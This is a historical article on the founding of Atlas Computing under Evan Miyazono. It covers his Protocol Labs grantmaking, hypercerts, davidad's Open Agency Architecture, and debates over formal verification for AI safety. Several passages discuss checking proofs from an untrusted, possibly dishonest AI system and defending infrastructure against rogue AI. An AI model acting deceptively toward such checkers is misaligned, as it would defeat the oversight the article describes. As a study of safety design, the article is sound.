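# Atlas Computing: its founding and early history under Evan Miyazono

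## Evan Miyazono's work at Protocol Labs before Atlas

Atlas Computing is a small US nonprofit that Evan Miyazono has led since it was formed in October 2023. It was set up to work on an AI safety design in which people write exact rules and an AI system must prove that its outputs obey them. By November 2025, Miyazono described a broader aim in *Atlas Computing updates* (2025), which was to make it easy for specialists to take on important, neglected problems related to powerful AI.

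The original design draws on formal methods, an older branch of computer science that covers formal specification and formal verification. A formal specification states, in a language a machine can check, what a program or system must and must not do. Formal verification means proving mathematically that the program or system meets its specification. For a program that sorts numbers, the specification would require the output to contain exactly the same numbers as the input, with none smaller than the one before it. Verification would prove this for every possible input, whereas ordinary testing only tries some of them.

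Miyazono earned a bachelor's degree (2010) and a master's (2011) in materials science and engineering at Stanford, and picked up minors in mathematics and computer science by accident, according to Protocol Labs Research's staff page *Evan Miyazono*. He then went to Caltech, where he was the physicist Andrei Faraon's first graduate student. He finished his PhD there in 2017 with work on a scalable optical quantum memory, a device that stores the quantum state of light and releases it later. He then joined Protocol Labs.

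### Protocol Labs and its research grants

Protocol Labs is the company behind IPFS and Filecoin. IPFS, the InterPlanetary File System, lets computers fetch files from one another instead of from one company's server. Filecoin is a blockchain-based market in which people with spare disk space are paid to store other people's data. According to Protocol Labs Network, the directory of its affiliates, Protocol Labs is a fully distributed company of more than 100 people. It often turned its internal teams into separate organizations, a process it called "nucleation", and now presents itself as an "innovation network" of more than 600 startups, funds, foundations and other groups.

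In April 2018 Protocol Labs announced a research arm, PL Research, and launched a grant programme with an initial commitment of $5 million. Miyazono explained the programme to developers in Lisbon the following month (*The Protocol Labs RFP Program*, Miyazono, 2018). He started PL Research and ran it for about five years, by his own account, and hired three people to manage its grants.

For each request for proposals (RFP), Protocol Labs described a problem from its own work and published it on GitHub with an award, initially between $5,000 and $200,000. Applicants submitted a research plan and did not need a complete solution. Reviewers judged the plan and the applicants' experience, and they could fund several teams to work on the same problem without reducing anyone's award. All results had to be open source. Later, in the grants repository it had opened in 2017, the company asked for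 proposals of at most five pages. Staff gave each proposal a formal check, then a technical committee read it in depth. Applicants could expect an answer within about seven weeks.

The grants followed the needs of Filecoin, a market that pays strangers to store files and so has to detect anyone who deletes a file but keeps collecting payment. In the first round, Protocol Labs received eleven proposals for five RFPs and made five grants in mid-2018, totaling a little over $300,000. Four went to cryptographers working on ways for a storage provider to prove that it holds its own copy of a file, or that it has held the file for a given period. The fifth went to a group studying data types that keep many copies of a document in sync without a master copy. Later calls covered routing, messaging and private retrieval of data, and one was titled "Changing the Internet". The storage proofs somewhat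 resemble the idea Atlas started from, since in both cases a party that nobody has to trust does the work and provides a proof that others can check. Whether they gave Miyazono that idea is a guess.

In 2021 Protocol Labs added grants for problems that applicants chose themselves. Its *PL Research Grants Launch* introduced seven types, including doctoral and postdoctoral fellowships, sabbaticals and summer grants. A year later, *Streamlining our grantmaking framework* (Bryson, Silin and Soares, 2022) cut these to four types with fixed amounts, because some of the others had proved "too complex, too niche, or too hard to administer".

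The total amount awarded is hard to establish. Miyazono credits the RFP programme with "$5M in grants to academic researchers", but in January 2023 Protocol Labs Research wrote in *Pausing PL Research Open Research Grants* (2023) that it had awarded "more than $1 million". The smaller figure appears to cover only the applicant-led grants that began in 2021, and a rough count supports this. Protocol Labs Research (2021) announced five doctoral and three postdoctoral fellowships in December 2021, and Protocol Labs Research (2022) added five doctoral fellowships, one postdoctoral fellowship and two summer grants by August 2022. At the later fixed rates of $60,000 for a doctoral fellowship, $100,000 for a postdoctoral fellowship and $40,000 for a summer grant, those sixteen awards would total $1.08 million. These rates date only from July 2022, so the amounts of earlier awards may have differed.

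As for the $5 million, it is exactly the sum that the company promised in 2018. The totals it later published fall well short of that:

- more than $500,000 through RFPs by March 2020, according to Protocol Labs Research
- more than $1 million in applicant-led grants by January 2023
- $750,000 to six teams in June 2023, for research on private retrieval of data, according to Protocol Labs Research

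These add up to about $2.25 million. That excludes a separate round of COVID-19 grants and the RFP awards made between 2020 and early 2023, for which the company named recipients but not amounts. Total spending could therefore have reached $5 million, but the public record does not confirm it, and Miyazono may be quoting the original commitment.

### Metascience and discourse graphs

PL Research also worked on metascience, or metaresearch, the study of how scientific discovery happens and how funding, incentives and publishing help or hinder it. Miyazono supported the writer Nadia Eghbal while she worked on *Working in Public*, her book about open-source software, and he led a group of up to five independent researchers called AbstractionLab. In one project, they tried to apply decentralization to the electricity grid. In 2021, according to Protocol Labs Research's *Metaresearch* page, the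 team took on three students for a ten-week summer programme in metaresearch and research management, and the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone joined as an adviser.

Of the metascience projects, Miyazono argued most fully for the discourse graph, which stores a scientific argument as a network of short notes instead of as an article. Each note is a question, a claim or a piece of evidence, and links between the notes record which evidence supports or opposes which claim. Joel Chan, an information scientist at the University of Maryland, built one about whether bans reduce antisocial behaviour in online forums. A reader who distrusts one of the studies in such a graph can challenge that single link without disputing the rest.

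Miyazono learned about discourse graphs when his team invited Chan to speak. Chan said that he gave new students access to his graph of notes instead of a stack of papers, and Miyazono immediately decided that this was the future of scientific collaboration. He explained why in an interview that Protocol Labs Research published in February 2023. He argued that a journal article usually comes at the end of 6 to 24 months of work, though the result others could use often appears in the first few months. With a discourse graph, researchers could share that result early and earn credit for one part of the work, such as a good experiment, without having to take a whole project from question to conclusion.

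There was little evidence that this worked in practice. Matt Akamatsu, a biologist at the University of Washington, said in the same interview that graphs helped new students in his laboratory settle in faster, but his was only one laboratory, and he had received a summer grant from PL Research. Chan and David Vargas, who won a grant in 2021 to build software for discourse graphs, wrote in their proposal that the main obstacle was getting people to write all the notes, since busy scientists have little reason to do it.

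### Network Goods

While PL Research was still making grants, Miyazono created Network Goods, a venture studio inside Protocol Labs. A venture studio starts projects with its own staff and money, then spins them out as separate organizations, which is close to what Atlas set out to do from 2025. Network Goods was running events by March 2022. It focused on public goods, such as open-source software and basic research, which markets tend to underfund because many people benefit whether or not they pay. Devcon's *Evan Miyazono*, a speaker's biography for the Ethereum developers' conference of October 2022, gives the studio's purpose as "new coordination tooling and incentive mechanisms" in support of human flourishing.

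At its largest the team had 25 people, contractors included, and a budget of up to about $7 million a year. Both figures come from Miyazono, and both are peaks. He counts five projects that the studio started and spun out in two years:

- **Hypercerts**, a nonprofit that develops certificates for work that has already benefited the public
- **Funding the Commons**, a conference series, now a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated social purpose)
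- **The Open Impact Foundation**, which he lists as a for-profit in spite of its name
- **gov4git**, a nonprofit that makes governance tools for open-source communities
- **Open Source Observer**, a for-profit that measures the effects of open-source software

Convergent Research's *Evan Miyazono*, a later biography, gives the same total of three for-profits and two nonprofits. A detailed account of the separation exists only for Open Source Observer. Its founders wrote in *Introducing Open Source Observer* that they left Protocol Labs in July 2023 with a small sum towards their startup costs and set up a company called Kariba.

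Network Goods also helped projects it did not own. It worked on discourse graphs and supported David "davidad" Dalrymple while he first proposed the Open Agency Architecture, the safety design from which Atlas began.

### How a hypercert works

According to the Hypercerts Foundation, Dalrymple also gave the first public presentation of the hypercerts research, at Funding the Commons in March 2022. The foundation traces the underlying idea, the "impact certificate", back to at least 2014. A small team began building the system on the Ethereum blockchain in late 2022.

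A hypercert is meant to let a funder pay for results after they exist. Suppose a team wants to rewrite an ageing piece of open-source encryption software, a job that would cost $40,000 and might fail.

1. An investor pays the team $40,000 in return for half of any certificate that comes out of the work.
2. The team finishes the rewrite and creates a hypercert, a blockchain record of who did what, when and for whom. It divides the record into 100 units, keeps 50 and gives the investor 50.
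3. A panel of experts looks at how many other projects have adopted the software and values the benefit at $120,000.
4. A foundation that cares about internet security accepts the valuation and buys all 100 units at $1,200 each. The team receives $60,000. The investor also receives $60,000, for a profit of $20,000.

If the rewrite had failed, the foundation would have paid nothing and the investor would have lost the $40,000.

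With an ordinary grant, the foundation would have paid $40,000 at the start, based on a proposal, and borne any loss itself. The hypercert moves that risk to the investor. *Impact Markets*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains this by comparing such a scheme to venture capital for charity. At the prices above, the investor breaks even on average if the rewrite has a two-in-three chance of success, since two-thirds of $60,000 is $40,000. At those odds the foundation would also pay $40,000 on average, the same as the grant. But investors want payment for carrying risk, so they would need better odds, and the foundation should expect to pay more than the grant would have cost. In exchange, it no longer has to predict which projects will succeed, and the team has a strong reason to do well.

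The price would be even higher for riskier work. If the rewrite had only a one-in-four chance of success, the investor's half would have to sell for $160,000. This matters because a draft of the Hypercerts white paper based its case for the project largely on uncertain work with a high possible payoff, which it described as often overlooked by funders.

The most serious objection is that the panel's $120,000 may overstate the rewrite's benefit. If two-thirds of the projects that adopted the new software would otherwise have switched to an equally good rival, the rewrite added only about $40,000 of benefit. The investor's half is then worth $20,000, and the investor has lost money on a project that worked. To value the rewrite correctly, the panel has to know what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding*, a research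 agenda on an Ethereum forum, still lists this as an open problem. It adds that paying after the fact can reward good results but cannot fine anyone for harm. If the rewrite opened a security hole, the team would at worst receive no payment.

The designers knew that hypercerts depended on good evaluation. Hypercerts' *Retrospective funding* suggested community votes, expert panels, firms similar to credit rating agencies, and automatic monitoring. The designers expected evaluators to build reputations over time, which may keep evaluators honest but does not help them determine what would have happened without the funded work. Network Goods had already tried one of these methods on a small scale in May 2022, when, according to Protocol Labs Research, it used quadratic voting to reward past contributions to Filecoin's code. In quadratic voting, each extra vote for the same project uses more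 of a voter's budget than the last, so a voter with one strong favourite cannot easily dominate the result.

### Leaving Protocol Labs

Miyazono's personal site gives neither a date nor a reason for his departure, and PL Research did not announce it on its blog. His job titles do not settle the date either. His Devcon biography from October 2022 describes his leadership of PL Research as past, but the discourse graph interview from February 2023 and his old staff page both list him as "Research Team Lead". He gave a talk on Filecoin, the Network Goods projects and the Open Agency Architecture in June 2023, and Atlas followed in October.

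Protocol Labs was cutting some of its research funding in those months. In January 2023, PL Research paused its applicant-led grants, citing "recent changes to our funding roadmap" and a temporary shift towards clearly scoped projects that the company needed. In March, the metascience group dropped its separate name, Network Research, and continued under Network Goods, according to Protocol Labs Research's *New directions in Network Research* (2023). Nothing on record connects these changes to Miyazono's decision to leave. Protocol Labs later gave money to Atlas, and Miyazono thanked it in *Atlas Computing updates* (2024).

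PL Research did not last long after Miyazono left. On 1 May 2024, a staff member of five years published a farewell on its blog, expecting it to be the site's last update (Protocol Labs Research, 2024). The staff member wrote that the group "may no longer exist as an organisation", though many of its people had moved to other teams in the Protocol Labs network. The grants programme is "indefinitely paused", and a banner on the old website now directs visitors to a successor called PL R&D.

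## The case for founding Atlas in 2023

Atlas grew out of Miyazono's work at Protocol Labs with Dalrymple, who usually goes by davidad. Miyazono writes that davidad and the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch jointly suggested he start what is now Atlas. Critch's research had already influenced davidad's Open Agency Architecture. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, davidad was optimistic about one of the architecture's hardest parts largely because of work by Critch and Scott Garrabrant on "boundaries", a mathematical account of what separates an agent from its surroundings.

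Davidad's post dates from 20 December 2022, according to *Open Agency Architecture* (Lakin, 2024), a forum index page that also credits the researcher Eric Drexler. He proposed separating jobs that a single trained network might otherwise do together. AI systems would help people build a model of the world that they could read and understand, and state what must not happen in it. Another system would search for a plan. A checker would then prove limits on how likely the plan was to break the safety conditions, across a range of possible models, not just one best guess.

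All of this depended on several unproven assumptions, including that people could write a readable set of conditions that would make catastrophe unlikely if met. davidad wanted a formal specification that would rule out some of the worst outcomes and secure a basic minimum of good ones, without trying to capture everything people value. He compared it to laws, which clearly prohibit some harms without defining a good life.

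In December 2023, two months after Atlas formed, the AI Alignment Forum entry *Atlas Computing* (Lakin, 2023) described it as a nonprofit "intended to house" davidad's Open Agency Architecture. But davidad was already taking the design to ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where it became the Safeguarded AI programme. In March 2024 he marked his original post as largely outdated and dropped the name "Open Agency Architecture". When Atlas announced itself in April 2024, it described its work as building prototypes and an ecosystem around davidad's programme.

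### How the design works

The April announcement gives a simpler version of the architecture, which works in four steps:

1. People write a specification. It lists at least the basic safety requirements for any answer, and may list everything else they want.
2. They question the specification with "non-learned" tools, which are ordinary programs with rules that a programmer wrote, as opposed to models trained on data. Such a tool might look for cases that the specification allows but its writers did not intend.
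3. A separate AI system produces a possible solution, along with evidence that the solution meets the specification. The strongest evidence is a mathematical proof.
4. A non-learned checker examines the evidence and accepts or rejects the solution.

The third step doesn't require anyone to trust the AI system. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is quick and simple, and the check would catch a bad proof whether the system was mistaken or dishonest.

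Suppose a bank wants a program that transfers money. Ana has $500 in her account and Ben has $200. The bank's staff write a specification that requires only that a transfer leave the total of all balances unchanged. The AI system writes code that subtracts an amount *f* from one account and adds it to another, along with a proof that the total cannot change because −*f* + *f* = 0. The checker accepts the code. Ben then tells the program to move $300 from Ana's account to his own. Ana now has $200, Ben has $500 and the total is still $700. The program met its specification but let Ben steal from Ana, because the specification didn't require the sender's consent.

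Something similar happened in *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (Farchi 2026), a case study from IBM Research. Farchi's plain-language rules said that the account losing money must belong to the user named as the sender. An AI system left out that condition when it translated the rules into a formal language. The proof that the total stays constant was still valid, so it did not reveal the omission, which Farchi found by reading the specification. Even the repaired version does not ensure consent, because it requires the named sender to own the account but not to have requested the transfer.

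### Safeguarded AI and Constitutional AI

Atlas received no money from ARIA, and davidad was not on its staff. Atlas said in 2024 that davidad's programme would answer basic research questions about models, specifications and verification, using systems such as the UK electricity grid as test cases. Atlas would build tools that did not depend on those answers, work on usable interfaces, and look for organizations willing to adopt the tools. One example was a review tool that government departments might get through a leading AI company. Atlas argued that departments already using such a tool would adopt the results of davidad's programme much faster.

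According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann now directs the £59 million programme, which narrowed its focus in May 2026 to open-source verification tools and cybersecurity. It is funding eight projects in those areas with £22 million. The new focus is much closer to what Atlas set out to do.

Atlas also compared its design with Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow a written set of principles. People write the rules in both, but those in Constitutional AI are broad enough that a language model has to interpret and enforce them. Atlas wanted a minimum set of rules exact enough for an ordinary program to enforce. One such rule could be "never take money from an account without its owner's instruction", whereas "be considerate to customers" would be too vague. Atlas therefore presented its design as an addition to Constitutional AI, or possibly a variety of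 it.

### Can people keep up with AI output?

The argument for Atlas rests on five claims:

- People cannot review AI output as fast as AI systems produce it.
- A program can check output against an exact specification.
- AI can make specifications and proofs cheap to write.
- Partial success would still reduce risk.
- A nonprofit can make the tools available to anyone.

Most of the public debate on these claims took place on the forum LessWrong and was about formal verification for AI safety in general, not Atlas itself. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) made the most detailed case against these claims, and *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) replied point by point. Ammann was already working on the ARIA programme and thanked Miyazono for comments on a draft, so the reply comes from someone close to Atlas.

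The 2023 forecast that human review would fall behind has held up well. Lahiri writes in *Intent Formalization* (2026) that AI now produces code faster than people can review it, and that many developers accept the code with little or no review.

Specifications may not solve the problem, because someone has to review them too. The bank's staff could skip the transfer code but would still need to read the rule about balances. davidad raised this difficulty himself in 2022, noting that people judge formal statements poorly even when they are only a few hundred lines long. He hoped that good specifications would be short, and that teams could review long ones piece by piece, as Google does with its code.

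There is now some evidence that a specification can stay short while the code grows. When Farchi added scheduled and repeating transfers to the banking program, the code grew from 106 lines to 265, but the rule about the total and its proof stayed the same. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes a much larger project, in which one person directing a small group of AI agents took five weeks to build a set of systems running from application code down to a chip design. Hickey read only the statements that the agents had proved, and no human reviewed the proofs. To make the statements easier to understand, the agents restated each one in simpler terms and proved that the original implied the restatement, so a reader could underestimate what had been proved but not overestimate it.

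Hickey, a specialist in formal methods, does not claim that other people could do the same. The people Atlas had in mind, such as government officials, would find even a simplified statement harder to judge.

### Proofs about the physical world

Dickson's main objection is that a proof covers symbols, not the world they describe. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on software for the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Dickson points out that this guarded against software bugs but did not guarantee a successful landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk, so perfect code would still leave about 80% of it.

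Biology is harder still. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would mean simulating it inside a human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also have to start from detailed measurements of the body that nobody can yet make.

Ammann answers that a model can be reliable without being precise, as long as it errs on the side of caution. If the danger starts at 60 degrees, it is enough for a model to establish that the temperature will stay below 50. For a virus, Ammann suggests checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair would let the virus into a cell, the virus cannot infect anyone. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies. Ammann admits that building a wider biological defence system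 on this test is too hard for current technology.

Some of the proposals Dickson criticized were also more modest than the article suggests. Martinez Suñe, a formal verification researcher who now works at ARIA, replied that the approach aims to quantify the risk and does not depend on a failure rate of zero. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote both papers that Dickson criticized, wrote in a comment on Ammann's post that he had never proposed to work out which DNA is safe. Under his proposal, a biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and DNA synthesis machines would have to be provably unable to make anything else. This avoids simulating the body, but it still requires a proof about a physical machine. Dickson asks how a buyer could know that the machine is the one described in the proof, with no hidden changes. Ammann proposes tying the proof to the machine with cryptography and tamper-resistant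 hardware, which moves some of the trust to the hardware.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing library, argued in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only moves the problem, since someone still has to show that the model matches reality. In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called the approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this was unfair to an idea less than a year old, but agreed that no compelling demonstration existed. A demonstration may now take longer, because ARIA has cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems. ARIA attributed the cancellation to the speed of AI progress, not to any failure of the models.

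So far, the critics have the stronger argument about the physical world. Their objections matter much less for the bank's program, where the balances and rules are already symbols inside a computer. Dickson supports this kind of verification and expects it to remain useful. The criticism therefore mostly doesn't apply to software, the first area Atlas chose, but it applies strongly to the second, forecasting whether chemicals are toxic.

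### The cost of proofs and specifications

Formal verification has existed for decades, but few projects use it, mainly because of the cost. *The Opportunity for AI and Formal Verification*, Atlas Computing's two-page summary for non-specialists, cited an estimate that verified code in one project cost about twice as much as similar unverified code. It predicted that AI could make verification widespread in "years not decades". Miyazono (2025), in *Set Laws AI Must Prove It's Following*, added that there were too few specialists to do the work by hand.

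Dickson accepted that AI would get better at finding proofs but expected it to help little with the earlier work of building models and writing specifications. Dickson thought that major help with that work would come only from AI far beyond human ability, and that by then it would be too late.

Atlas was right about proofs. Ammann noted in early 2025 that AI systems had gone from solving 26% of the problems in miniF2F, a standard test of mathematical proof, to 63% in a year. By August 2026, Hickey reported that machine-checked proof had stopped being an extra burden and now made it practical to use so much AI work. However, in the chip design that Hickey first submitted, only 288 of the 902 one-bit storage elements came from designs the proof checker had covered. AI agents wrote the rest as ordinary hardware code.

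Specifications have improved too, though less reliably. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models could write formal specifications for 581 programming contest problems. It ran each specification on known inputs and outputs, including cases that contestants had devised to break one another's programs. The best model's specifications passed every test for 77.8% of the problems. Other leading models managed 51.1% to 57.8%, and open-source models at most 25.5%.

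The failures resembled the bank's mistake. Some specifications accepted wrong answers. For example, if the task is to find the first place where a number appears in a list, a specification that accepts any place where it appears would let a faulty program pass with a valid proof. Having another AI system review the specifications was not enough, because it missed 26% of the failures that the tests caught.

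These results are from May 2026, and newer models may well do better. The results already count against Dickson's view that AI would be of little use for specifications until it was too late. But contest problems are easier than most real requests in one important way, because the people who write them state exactly what they want. A bank's staff may not have thought about consent at all. Lahiri argues that only the user can ultimately judge whether a specification is correct, and describes one that expert reviewers had rated as strong. It was meant to describe the items that two lists have in common, but an automated test showed that an empty list would always satisfy it. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) points out that the standard automatic checks find errors of form in a specification but cannot detect whether it matches what the user meant.

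The hardest part is now deciding what to ask for and noticing what is missing. Atlas's list of tools to build already included software for this, which would help people understand and compare specifications and find unusual cases in them. That looks like the best of its early choices in hindsight.

### Would partial success help?

Atlas expected its tools to be useful even if the complete design never worked. In a February 2024 letter, Miyazono proposed starting with safety guarantees in narrow areas, as other kinds of engineering do, and then filling in the gaps between them. As evidence that narrow guarantees are worth having, Atlas cited a programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, that produced formally verified software for an unmanned aircraft. The software withstood a team of attackers who had physical access to the aircraft.

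Hatfield-Dodds likes verified software but argues that it cannot replace work on AI safety. Software with explicit rules will not match machine learning at what machine learning does best, so companies will keep building general AI systems, and someone will have to deal with the risks. Restricting AI to answering questions does not help much either, because a user can turn such a system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answers automatically.

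Ammann replies that verified software would protect power grids, water supplies and other infrastructure from both rogue people and rogue AI systems. AI that only finds bugs helps attackers as much as defenders, but attackers cannot find a certain kind of bug in software proved free of it. This is a good argument for using verified software to limit the damage a dangerous AI system could do. However, such software would not make the AI system itself safer, which was Hatfield-Dodds's point.

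Atlas had also hoped, more ambitiously, that cheap and easy verification would draw research away from risky general AI. There is little sign that this has happened. Hickey's agents ran on ordinary consumer AI subscriptions, so verification became cheap because of the same general systems that Atlas had hoped to draw attention away from. ARIA had hoped to show that an AI service with safety guarantees could be a less risky alternative to general-purpose chat, but it changed course after general AI advanced faster than it had projected. It had also assumed that developers might not release high-risk AI openly, and it now considers that assumption false.

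### Why a nonprofit?

Atlas said it became a nonprofit because, if its design turned out to be the best way to reduce AI risk, anyone who followed good safety practices should be able to use it and get help with it. A company might prefer to keep the design from its competitors, but Atlas said that as a nonprofit it would have to support any partner interested in using it.

Critics on LessWrong did not take up this point, but it has obvious difficulties. A nonprofit depends on donors, and useful software often needs a company to sell and maintain it. Atlas said it might help start for-profit companies where a product needed more capital. But investors in such a company might not want Atlas to help its rivals, and Atlas did not explain what it would do then. A nonprofit is also not the only way to keep the tools open, since ARIA is now paying for an open-source toolkit with public money.

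## The first team, funders and projects

Miyazono told supporters in February 2024 that Atlas Computing had spent its first months mostly on fundraising, planning, writing and meeting people. When Atlas announced itself on LessWrong on 12 April 2024, it had no office and only two people, chief executive Miyazono and software lead Daniel Windham.

### Staff and partners

Windham was working with Miyazono by February 2024. Windham had earlier co-led software development for STITCHES, a DARPA toolchain for connecting separate systems, and worked on programming environments at the MIT Media Lab and elsewhere, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Daniel Windham*. Schmidt Sciences gives Windham's later title as chief technology officer.

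In April 2024 Atlas advertised for a researcher, a product lead and a chief operating officer. Five people joined over the following year:

| Person | Work at Atlas | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Mishaal Lahkani | Operations, communications and events | From 1 July 2024 |
| Mehmet Sencan | Prototypes of hardware-enabled governors | From mid-2024, at first for three months |
| Bogdan Stanciu | Product lead | From 1 August 2024 |
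| Jason Gross | Specification tools | Early 2025 until April 2025 |
| Alexandre Rademaker | Specification tools, part-time | From spring 2025 |

Miyazono spelled the surname "Lahkani" in his July 2024 letter, which may be a slip for the more common "Lakhani". In *Q4 kickoff update*, Miyazono (2024) wrote that the team had four people that October, plus a contractor who was likely to leave and start a separate organization. They planned to get together in person for the first time in November. Miyazono did not mention Lahkani or Stanciu in his letters of March and April 2025, and it is unclear how long either stayed.

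The main outside partner was Shaowei Lin, a researcher at the Topos Institute, an applied mathematics research nonprofit. Lin worked with Atlas under two contracts between the organizations in 2024, then returned briefly and part-time in spring 2025 after leaving Topos.

Sources call Miyazono either "founder" or "co-founder" of Atlas Computing. Neither the April 2024 announcement nor his letters up to April 2025 named a second founder, any board members or any advisers. At the time of the announcement, Atlas Computing was still looking for "experienced and highly engaged board members" who could help it find money.

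### Money and legal status

In February 2024, Miyazono reported that Atlas had $800,000 "in-flight" from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which recommends grants mainly on behalf of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. By April, Atlas had raised nearly $1 million, mostly from SFF and Protocol Labs.

The SFF money came as speculation grants, which SFF pays before its reviewers have compared all the applicants in a round. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), an organization keeps the whole grant even if the reviewers later recommend less. Atlas received $795,000, but the reviewers in the 2024 round recommended only $184,000, so SFF owed it nothing more.

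Atlas had no tax-exempt status of its own at first. It used a fiscal host, an established organization that receives and holds money for a project. The host was Metagov, whose accounts for Atlas are public on the website Open Collective. By April 2026, the Open Collective ledger showed $2,070,077 raised and $1,902,970 paid out. The largest contributors were:

| Contributor | Amount | First payment |
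|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Bank Donor Advised Fund | $805,000 | April 2024 |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | $360,000 | March 2025 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $300,000 | February 2025 |
| Protocol Labs | $250,000 | May 2024 |
| Vanguard Charitable | $170,000 | July 2024 |
| Amazon | $75,000 | February 2026 |
| Good Forever Foundation | $40,000 | March 2025 |

Protocol Labs first appears in May 2024, a month after the announcement, so the "nearly $1M" probably included some money that donors had promised but not yet paid.

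About 65% of the total came through four organizations that manage donor-advised funds: the Silicon Valley Bank fund, Silicon Valley Community Foundation, Vanguard Charitable and the much smaller Daffy Charitable Fund. A donor-advised fund is an account from which a donor recommends gifts to charities. The ledger does not identify the donors behind these payments, so it cannot be fully matched with the grants that funders report. For example, Open Philanthropy recommended $100,000 to Atlas for "exploration and proposal development", but the ledger does not list Open Philanthropy by name and the grant page is undated.

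In August 2025 Atlas Computing reported that it had received a letter from the IRS, the US tax agency, recognizing it as a tax-exempt 501(c)(3) charity in its own right. Some money still went through other organizations. Amazon's contribution reached the Metagov account six months later. In its 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $2,049,000 from Tallinn and $727,000 from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, for Atlas's general support. It listed the nonprofit Convergent Research, where Miyazono had become a fellow, as the recipient. Together the two amounts exceed everything on the ledger since 2024.

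### Boundaries workshops and the toxicity competition

Two of the earliest projects dealt with the harder, physical side of the Open Agency Architecture. One was a series of small workshops on "boundaries", the work by Critch and Garrabrant that had encouraged davidad. Miyazono had co-organized such events by February 2024, and ACX Grants, a programme run by the blogger Scott Alexander, contributed $40,000 to one of them. Another was scheduled for 10–14 April in Berkeley, with Miyazono again as co-organizer. In his letters, he reported no research results from the workshops but mentioned a public email list on verifiable safety guarantees, which he called "delightfully active".

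The other project was a competition to predict whether chemicals are toxic. Atlas modelled it on CASP, a recurring contest in which teams predict the shapes of proteins before the organizers reveal the measured ones. In a toxicity version, teams would predict how new compounds affect the body, and their predictions would be scored against laboratory results.

Atlas Computing aimed to show that people could write a useful, objective specification for a physical system. The specification would be written in terms of a list of measurable biological effects. For example, it could require that a new drug not damage liver cells below a certain dose. With accurate forecasts of these effects, a program could check a proposed molecule against that rule before anyone made it.

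Miyazono drafted a proposal to run the project as a focused research organization, a time-limited nonprofit team that builds one scientific tool or dataset too large for a university laboratory. But he put it on the "back burner" in February 2024. In April he still expected to speak about it at a biotechnology conference in May, but his later letters did not mention it. Atlas therefore never tested its claim that specifications could work outside software, where critics of the approach had their best arguments.

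### The toolchain report

Atlas's work on software went better. In April 2024 it was finalizing a contract with Topos Institute for a roadmap to make formal methods much cheaper and easier to use. Miyazono expected a list of projects ready to start in May. The work led to a report on AI-powered tools for formal verification, which Atlas released quietly by late July. Protocol Labs and SFF paid for the report, and Topos's *Team* page lists Atlas among the organizations whose grants supported the institute's work.

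The reasoning began with security. In *Safety by Shared Synthesis*, Lin (2024) argued that widespread verification would shift the advantage to the defenders of critical infrastructure. Atlas Computing explained in its two-page summary that defenders would otherwise fall behind, because an AI system that can find a flaw may be able to write the attack and the repair at once, but the repair takes time to reach every machine.

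The summary called for four kinds of tools:

- software that turns plain language into formal specifications
- software that helps people understand, compare and improve specifications
- software that writes programs from specifications with little human input
- software that proves that the programs meet the specifications

When outside components changed, a program's owner could also keep the old specification and have AI generate new code to suit the new components.

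In *Formal AI-assisted code specification and synthesis*, the abstract of a talk on the roadmap, Lin preferred "correct-by-construction" code to code written the way language models normally write it, one short piece of text at a time. For the bank's transfer program, a language model would usually write the whole program first, and someone would then try to prove that it kept the total of all balances unchanged. If the proof failed, they would have to find the mistake and start again.

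A correct-by-construction tool would start from the rule about the total. It might first split the job into two parts, subtracting an amount *f* from one balance and adding *f* to another. The tool would accept this split only with a proof that any code doing both parts would obey the rule. It would then turn each part into code in the same way, so the program and its proof would be completed together. But the method wouldn't fix a bad rule, so Ben could still take Ana's money.

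Lin also showed simple demonstrations of what language models could do without special training. The demonstrations covered only parts of the roadmap, and the next step was to find out whether programmers would use such tools.

### From Rust to the Specification IDE

Atlas signed a second contract with Topos so that Windham and Lin could build prototypes during the rest of 2024. They chose to start with InterAgent, a tool from the roadmap. According to Miyazono, they wanted to find out whether ordinary software developers could easily write and debug formal specifications with help from AI.

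They planned to build on Aeneas, an existing system that translates Rust programs into Lean or Coq. Rust is a popular language for software that must be fast and reliable, and Lean and Coq are languages in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. A bank's developer could write the transfer program in Rust as usual. Aeneas would translate it into a mathematical function, and the developer could attach a statement such as "for every two balances and every amount, the sum after the transfer equals the sum before". A proof of that statement would also apply to the Rust program, as long as the translation was faithful.

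Miyazono does not report a trial with developers in his later letters, so it is unclear whether they found this easy. By March 2025 the work had moved to a broader tool, the Specification IDE. An IDE, or integrated development environment, is a program for writing, testing and correcting code, and this one would help developers do the same with specifications.

Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, paid for the project with a ten-month grant from its Science of Trustworthy AI programme. It described a tool for "generating, reviewing, and validating formal specifications for computer code", which would help test AI systems that write code. Atlas would first try to turn plain-language descriptions of cryptography into formal specifications, and Miyazono hoped to try the same method later on other kinds of policy.

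That covered the first two items on Atlas's list of tools. By April 2025, Atlas had partnered with the Beneficial AI Foundation on the others. Atlas would take the harder problem, generating specifications and checking that they were right, and the foundation would prove that code met them.

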